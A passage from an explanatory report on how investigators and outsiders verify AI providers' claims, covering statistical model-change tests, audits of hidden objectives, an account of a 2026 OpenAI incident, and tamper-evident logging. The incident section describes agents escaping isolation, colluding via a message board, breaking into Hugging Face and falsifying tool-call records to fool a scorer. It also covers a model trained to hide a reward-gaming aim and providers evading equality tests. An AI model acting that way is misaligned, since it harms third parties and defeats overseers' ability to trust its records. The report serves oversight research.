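7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

She therefore needs about 2,900 prompts before the change and 2,900 after it. With 200 prompts in each group, she would detect the fall only about 11% of the time. If Anthropic's "3%" meant 3% of the original score, a pass rate of 80% would have fallen to 77.6%, and she would need about 4,500 prompts per group.

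An outsider needs far fewer tasks if she gives both versions the same ones. If 5% of the tasks change from pass to fail and 2% change from fail to pass, about 600 tasks are enough to detect the drop. But random sampling of the model's outputs makes more results flip in both directions, so the saving would probably be smaller.

Detecting a fault that affects only some requests takes far more prompts. If the wrong servers in August 2025 had cut the pass rate from 80% to 70% on the requests they handled, the overall rate in the worst hour would have been 78.4%, and detecting the fall would have taken about 10,000 prompts per group. In early August, when 0.8% of requests went to those servers, it would have taken almost four million per group. Sticky routing makes detection even harder, because many prompts from one session may all reach the same server and then count as little more than one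 test.

Someone who repeats a test every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with e-values, numbers that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. Its monitor multiplies each new e-value into a running product. If the model hasn't changed, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many tests she runs.

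### Comparing the answers themselves

A pass rate discards most of what is in an answer. A two-sample test compares the whole text and asks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took one collection from a model's published weights and another from a company that claimed to serve the same model. They lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where the text matched. The distance between the two sources is then

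distance = matches within the first + matches within the second − 2 × matches between them

where each term is an average over pairs.

In the refund example, suppose one source answers "90" 20% of the time and the other 60%, and both otherwise answer "30". Two answers from the first source match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the second with probability 0.52. An answer from one matches an answer from the other with probability 0.44. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. If the two sources were identical, it would be 0, apart from chance. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, measure the distance between the groups, and repeat this many times.

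With an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of deliberate changes, including quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (services that give customers access to a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter 1% significance level for each test. Every audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would.

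The test can flag an honest provider. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that running the same weights with different software can trigger it. They sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

Cai and colleagues also showed how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. If it sent only 20% of requests to a quantized copy, the test raised an alarm hardly more often than by chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because a system prompt can make it give a different one.

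### More sensitive tests

Some services return the probabilities behind each token, which allow a much more sensitive test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, so they average them over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones. They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models, including versions that had received only one extra training step.

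| Method | What it compares | Chance of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in the third column. The group then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes, including 11 at the provider Chutes and 9 at Fireworks. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's endpoints did not return them in March 2025.

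*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does almost as well with text alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, so that the answer varies between requests even at the lowest temperature. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, ten requests will all give the same answer only about 0.2% of the time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, and the group tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. However, a harmless change of chips or software might also break the tie.

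Neither method identifies the cause of a change. The 2025 paper explicitly does not try to distinguish between fine-tuning, a new system prompt and different hardware. An investigator can narrow down the cause by choosing what to compare and keeping the rest constant. For example, *KBF* (2026), which audits 16 commercial endpoints, fixes the company that serves each reference model and switches off automatic rerouting. Otherwise, a difference between two companies' servers could look like a change of model.

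It is still hard to detect when a provider sends only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) keeps false alarms below 10% on unaltered endpoints, but notes that a test that never raises an alarm would also meet this standard. In one of the paper's checks, which used 200 queries, the detection rate was zero even when another model answered a quarter of the requests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow" services, which offer unofficial access to well-known models, and found signs that some had swapped or downgraded the model. The study had no record of what ran on their servers, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of its tests, which a close enough imitation could have passed.

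### One model, many vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many vendors run them. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's public testing project, reports large differences between vendors in tool calls, the messages a model writes to make software do something. A tool call must follow a fixed format, so a program can check the format without judging whether the answer is good.

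vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the figures for Moonshot's own service. In 4,000 requests, it made 1,286 tool calls and none had a format error, so its true error rate was very probably below about 0.23%. An engineer then tried to get the same performance from the published weights with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and described the first results as "broken". The weights could clearly produce valid calls, so he had good reason to look for the fault in the software or its settings.

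Moonshot has since added tests that point to particular faults. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*, a mathematics test with long answers catches errors in the stored results of earlier computations and damage from quantization that short tests can miss. An image test checks how the vendor prepares pictures before they reach the model, so a vendor that failed only this test would have reason to check that step first.

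Moonshot sells its own access to the model, so it competes with these vendors. This conflict of interest matters less than it would with a postmortem, because most of the tests are public and a vendor can rerun them. Outsiders can't test Claude this way without Anthropic's cooperation, because they have no trusted copy of the weights to compare with.

### Was the API really unaffected?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the Claude Code problems had not affected its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the model. The company said it had been able to confirm this immediately but did not explain how.

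Customers were best placed to check if they called the API directly and had saved answers to a fixed set of prompts from before March 4. They could have repeated the prompts in March and April and compared the old and new answers with a two-sample test. A customer who became suspicious only in April could not go back and collect the earlier answers. Finding no change would be weak evidence if the test was small, since a test with 200 pass-or-fail tasks would miss a fall of three percentage points about nine times in ten.

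Someone without old answers could still have tested whether the three changes were enough to cause the decline. She could have run a set of coding tasks through the API with high effort, the full reasoning history and no length limit, then repeated them while introducing Claude Code's changes one at a time. But all these runs would have used the weights and servers of that day, so they couldn't have shown whether Anthropic had altered those as well.

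The claim also depends on what counts as a fault in the API. If Cherny was right that adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning, other software that used the feature with Opus 4.6 may have had the same problem, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that its servers were working as designed. I think the claim is probably right about the servers, because the three changes explain many of the complaints from March and April, though they don't explain the decline in February.

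### Whether the fault reached one answer

Even when a fault is certain, it may not have affected the answer in dispute. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the wrong refund period 5% of the time on a sound server and 50% of the time on a faulty one. If 16% of requests go to faulty servers, as in the worst hour of August 2025, the chance that a particular wrong answer came from one is

(0.16 × 0.50) / (0.16 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.05) ≈ 66%

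If only 0.8% of requests go there, the chance is about 7%. The customer would see the same words in both cases. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer would be much stronger evidence, because a model that is working properly hardly ever writes one there.

An investigator can get the 5% and perhaps the 50% by testing the endpoint, if the fault is still present and someone can tell which servers have it. To find out which server handled the customer's question, they need the provider's routing log from that day.

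## What have investigators admitted inside a company been able to establish?

An outsider who needs a routing log, a reward model or a list of training documents has to persuade the provider to grant access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much such access helps. They planted a fault in a model themselves, so they could judge other people's attempts to find it.

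The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. The model also began to exploit quirks that this training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to that aim.

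Four teams who knew nothing about this then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into parts that people can often recognise as concepts.

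With only four teams, luck could explain this result. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The task was also easier than most real ones, because the training data contained documents that described the quirks outright. People investigating ChatGPT's goblins could not have counted on finding a document that said a reward favored creature words.

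### What an investigator should ask for

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating real incidents with AI agents, where nobody knows the cause in advance. They sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and include its training data, feedback and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the task, the available tools and any misleading text the agent reads. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent dealt with that situation, such as overlooking a fact, misunderstanding a request, making a bad decision or carrying out a good one badly.

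In the refund case, an old returns page in the training data would be a system factor, and a customer's leading question would be a contextual one. If the assistant had the current policy in its input and misread the number, the error would be cognitive.

According to the framework, telling these apart requires activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Investigating system factors requires the documentation and, ideally, a copy of the system that the investigator can run.

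### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent must prove it got in by bringing back a "flag", a piece of data from inside. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

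OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

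The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. By Ezell and colleagues' standard, the investigators had excellent logs but very little access to the system that had produced them.

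### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. They could use these transcripts to learn how agents carried out the attack, but not what share of the agents joined, because the search would have missed most of those that stayed out.

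After the investigators noted this kind of gap in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had accessed the main message board between July 7 and July 13. With the broader set, the investigators could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

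The extra data also corrected a basic misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a name that appeared throughout the messages. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent, which had sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days, the published account could have missed the most important organiser of the agents' early work.

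The investigators checked whether they had all the relevant transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

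Figures like these are only rough estimates because they come from a sample of 100. If an investigator failed to trace 5 of the 100 messages, for instance, the true share of untraceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The method is still good, because the messages and the transcripts came from separate records. An agent missing from the transcripts would leave messages that matched nothing, so to hide it, someone would have to remove it consistently from both records. An investigator with only one log can't run this check.

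The check doesn't cover messages that agents left elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages the agents had exchanged through the same package repository. The investigators found this estimate consistent with their impressions but did not examine it carefully. They also found agents sharing files through other services, and judged from the transcripts that this was a small part of the total.

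It is also uncertain whether the board was intact when OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran the repository. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier in the month and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but say they can't rule it out.

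### When the record is false from the start

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed an agent running one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues say every case they found was a small and obvious test.

The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the permitted weakness. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. The agents wanted to be able to fake a legitimate success and, as far as their reasoning shows, were not trying to hide from people.

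The number 96 comes from an automatic search that missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. Estimates of how many agents showed interest in tampering depend even more on the method. The main search found such interest in at least 20% of the agents, while earlier searches with looser criteria found it in around half.

Preparing a fake tool call took steps that appeared in the transcript, which made the tests easier to find. The investigators also argue that larger falsifications are unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because agents probably wouldn't have gone from crude tests to perfect concealment without some intermediate attempts, and the searches found none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches that had already missed a simple case.

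Even a tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because nobody altered them after the system wrote them. The lesson probably doesn't apply to the refund assistant, which only answers questions and can't interfere with its own records. It matters for agents that can run programs on the machines that log their actions.

### An analyst from the same family

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. The three investigators could not have read them in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the data and write reports, which came to well over a thousand pages. OpenAI supplied the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

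GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

They did catch ordinary errors. One copy of Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

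The agents' reasoning may have biased Sol's summaries, much as Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitor. Repeating part of the analysis with the chains of thought hidden from Sol would have shown how much the agents' excuses had affected the summaries.

The investigators spot-checked Sol's work by hand where they could, although the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. They say they are less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident, but they could not have produced an account in the time they had without Sol. A few misread transcripts would matter less for a count of messages per hour than for a description of what the agents were thinking, because the description depends on which passages Sol picked out.

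### The order of events

The report is strongest on the sequence of events. The first agent began posting on the main board at about 23:00 UTC on July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined and worked out how to generate the flag for any task. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, the agents were running their own programs on the company's servers. Many of them stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

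Several records support this account. The messages and the transcripts are consistent with each other, and Hugging Face's own published timeline gives the same date for the end of the attack. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times, then tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The investigators are much less certain about the days before July 7. Agents had already used an earlier message board, but OpenAI says that replacing the repository on July 6 erased it. The investigators saw one transcript from that period, and OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps. They also don't know why so many agents stopped at once on July 12, but guess that some outside process shut the agents down.

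### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Much of the evidence is what agents wrote in their reasoning and to each other, and the experiments on hints showed that such text can leave out what influenced a model.

The agents' conduct in this case supports the same conclusion. They could already generate any flag, so they had little use for stolen answers. They warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, because they thought the scorer would disqualify an agent whose transcript showed the flag too early. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others understand the scorer. So much effort to avoid a check that did not exist is hard to explain unless their belief in it affected what they did.

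The evidence is weaker on why agents joined an attack that they recognised as unethical and outside their task. The investigators say that the agents expected the attack to help with the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. But the agents were also giving each other assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. The agents would have written much the same enthusiastic text whichever explanation is right.

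A counterfactual test could show whether the assignments on the board led an agent to join the attack. An investigator would restart the agent from the moment it found the board, remove the assignments but leave the technical information, and count how often it still joined. Anthropic used this method on Mythos 5, and the results contradicted part of what the model's own reasoning suggested. At OpenAI, the model behind 95% of the agents was locked away for a good security reason, so investigators had to infer motive from what they could read, without experiments.

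### The impossible tasks

OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone in. Wijk and colleagues think the impossible tasks did contribute, because an agent that can't succeed honestly will search widely for ways to cheat. In this case the search led to the package repository, and through it to the other agents.

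This is plausible, and the agent that founded the board had indeed concluded that its task was impossible. But the transcripts include only agents that reached the board, so they can't show how often agents with solvable tasks stayed away from it. A simple count would help. Suppose that 35% of all the tasks were impossible, and that 80% of the agents on the board had impossible ones. An agent with an impossible task would then have been

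(0.80 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.65) ≈ 7.4

times as likely to end up there as an agent with a solvable task. If only 35% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, the ratio would be 1, and the explanation would be in trouble.

Even a ratio of 7 wouldn't show whether repeated failure makes an agent more likely to cheat or whether an agent that can't finish runs for longer and so has more time to find the board by chance. OpenAI could distinguish the two by rerunning the test with only solvable tasks and giving some agents extra time.

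The impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the July test began.

That something was presumably in the training, which the agreed questions did not cover. The investigators learned some facts about how the main model was trained and used, but OpenAI removed them from the published report as trade secrets. Using the categories of Ezell and colleagues, the investigation revealed a lot about contextual factors, something about cognitive factors and almost nothing about system factors.

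### Who set the questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions before the work began, and OpenAI chose the dates it would cover. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the quality of its own investigation of the incident, and whether its planned repairs would be effective. OpenAI added one of the questions, about ExploitGym, and the answer attributes part of the cause to a benchmark that other people designed. The answer may still be right, but a company that can choose the questions can influence the overall impression without changing the answers.

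OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can therefore see roughly where material is missing, but not what it contained.

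METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other companies from admitting outside investigators. The investigators write that this pressure affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

### Is this independence?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of an employee, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with an unqualified no.

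Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Gyges, the money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

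Some of this also applies to the OpenAI investigation. The $400,000 worth of computing is the kind of benefit Gyges has in mind, although it was less like a gift because the investigators used it on OpenAI's own transcripts. OpenAI could also have declined to invite them back after the first visit.

The investigators had defended themselves in the report. They took no payment, published the terms, listed the limitations and described the pressure on their own judgement. They also argued that bringing researchers in early sets a valuable precedent. Their defence answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of dependence, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

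The published work is a better guide to how much the conflict matters than anyone's account of their motives. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR evidently doesn't always agree with the companies it reviews, but one disagreement isn't enough to establish how often it softens a finding or drops a line of inquiry.

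In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in her own name a month after the investigation, Cotra (2026) was uneasy about the words "verifying" and "auditing". She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant, who can check figures against agreed rules, an evaluator of AI models mostly has to offer a judgement, which other people can assess only if they can see the evidence for it.

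### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR had already worked inside several companies on narrower terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across its fourth cybersecurity incident after gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the evidence before METR had looked at it.

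Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's new arrangement on October 15. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

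Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator. Organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is at the top level. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can insist on redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

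This answers part of Gyges's objection, since a company that can't block a report has less power over its author. But access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and there are still few investigators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but said six people can't audit a company of this kind when large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The OpenAI investigation supports his point, since its three investigators had to leave most of the reading to a model they couldn't fully trust.

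METR published reviews in the following weeks under earlier agreements, whose terms varied a lot. The reviews concern Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, not its cybersecurity incidents.

| Work | What METR's team could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, published in August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
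| Review of misalignment risks at Anthropic, October | The internal version of the Risk Report and nothing else | Veto it or redact any part |
| Review of automated research at Anthropic, November | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools and staff, with listed exceptions | Redact narrow categories, but not veto |

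The October review was the most limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to stop publication but removed nothing. They made minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic's right to stop publication may have discouraged the reviewers from writing anything it would have wanted removed. They also relied on the company's own description of its evidence, so they could assess its reasoning but could not verify the facts.

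METR had far more access for its November review but could publish far less of what it learned. Its staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and saw measurements from training, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

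In a longer report published the same day, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate was uncertain, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot easily check this causal claim because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had influenced METR most.

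In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR also published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

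Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research. The second reason is serious and applies to many investigations of training, because the facts that would show why a model behaves as it does would often also help a competitor build one.

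## What would let outsiders check a provider's records?

Even an investigator who visits a provider's offices has to read records that the provider wrote. Several technical methods can make these records harder to alter, or link them to the computation that produced an answer. Nearly all work only if the provider sets them up before anything goes wrong.

### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash. In a hash-chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real ones often have 64.

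| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Altered text | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched returns-2021 | a41f | Fetched returns-2026 | 7c02 |
| 2 | Answered "You have 90 days" | 93be | Unchanged | d15a |
| 3 | Chat ended | 5e70 | Unchanged | 08c9 |

Suppose the shop wants to hide that its harness fetched the old policy. If it edits entry 1 without changing the hashes, anyone who recomputes the first hash gets 7c02 instead of a41f. If it also corrects that hash, entry 2 no longer matches it, so the shop has to recompute every later hash in the log.

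The shop could instead recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second and produce a consistent log ending in 08c9. To catch this, someone outside the shop must hold the original last hash, 5e70. A timestamping service can sign and date that hash without seeing the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust an operator that keeps such a log to itself. An operator might also show different versions to different people, so the system in *NovaFabric* (2026) has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. If the shop sends out a hash only once a day, it can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

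*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permanent log that could still accommodate people's right to have their data deleted. The log keeps the text encrypted and later clears it without removing the entry, so the chain of entries stays unbroken. An investigator could then no longer read the conversation, but she could see that it had been logged.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

The hash chain protects only what the log received. If the harness recorded the wrong file name, or never recorded the file, every hash will still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an AI agent whose log lists three emails. The log is chained and signed and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway shows four emails from the same account. The gateway reveals the missing email because other people run it and every outgoing email has to pass through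 it.

Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), which examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one. In the experiment, a hash chain over a harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record, since even the best reader in the study noticed only half of the alterations.

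In the refund case, the shop's harness can record what it sent to the model, and the provider can record what arrived. If each keeps a hash of the request, an investigator can compare the hashes without seeing the text. Neither company could later add the old policy to the record or remove it without the other's help. For agents that act on other companies' systems, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the company receiving a request should sign a receipt for it and publish the receipt in encrypted form.

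Whether an investigator needs a complete log depends on the claim being checked. One authentic record of the old policy in the model's input is enough to refute a claim that the assistant always used the current policy. To confirm that claim, an investigator would need evidence that the log includes every request.

### A receipt for the answer

The customer's screenshot of "You have 90 days" is easy to fake, so the shop could accuse her of doing so. A digital signature would protect her, because only the holder of a secret key can make one, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to attach a signed statement to each answer, containing a hash of the request and a hash of the response. If someone changes a word of either, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed statement.

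The provider's receipt would cover the request the shop's harness sent, which includes policy text the customer never saw. AEX therefore lets companies between the customer and the provider sign for the changes they make. Guan states that a receipt does not prove which weights ran, that there was no hidden prompt, or that the signer was honest.

A provider could tie the answer to a model version by adding a hash of the weights to the receipt. The hash might be false, but the provider would have committed to it before any dispute. If it later gave an investigator different weights, their hash would not match the one on the receipt.

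Some providers already sign part of their output. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks and that Google does something similar for Gemini, which lets their servers recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Outsiders cannot use these signatures to check where the text came from.

### Keeping the old model

A hash can identify a file of weights but can't restore one that the provider has deleted. To replay a March conversation in June, someone must have kept the weights, the system prompt and the serving software.

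Storage cost is a weak reason for a provider not to keep model weights and conversation records. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The refund conversation had 1,871 tokens, or roughly 7.5 kilobytes of text, so a million conversations of that length would take up about 7.5 gigabytes. Providers would find it harder to keep old software and chips working and to protect every copy of the weights from theft.

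In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise makes later replays possible, but it does not give outsiders access, and a replay would still need the old prompt and software.

Copies of the model saved between training stages would be even more useful, because an investigator could use them to repeat Huang and Cai's stage-by-stage test on a closed model.

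### Asking the chip what it ran

A replay shows what the preserved files do, but not that the same files were running in March. Hardware attestation can help show which files were running. Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operating system cannot read. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software when it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

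The method can also keep the weights secret, which is a good answer to the trade secrets objection. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), a server program with public code loads the weights, computes their hash and includes it in the signed evidence. Outsiders can read the code and confirm, without seeing the weights, that they are the ones an auditor tested. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and has the hardware sign one statement covering the system prompt, inputs, model and output.

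*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that such hardware slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. But the survey also says that the hardware's designers have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low. That is a serious weakness when the company under investigation keeps the machines in its own building. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker and does not cover Google's TPUs, the chips involved in one of Anthropic's faults in August 2025.

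Attestation also can't show that the code was correct. A chip would have signed the software with Anthropic's sampling bug just as it would have signed the repaired version. An investigator could at least have used the signature to identify which version to examine.

### Repeating the calculation

Someone with the model's weights can check an answer by recomputing it, if they can allow for rounding differences between machines. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this.

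The provider and the checker first agree on the weights, the settings and the random seed. For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. The sampler uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, multiplies that number by the temperature and adds it to the logit. The token with the highest total comes next in the answer.

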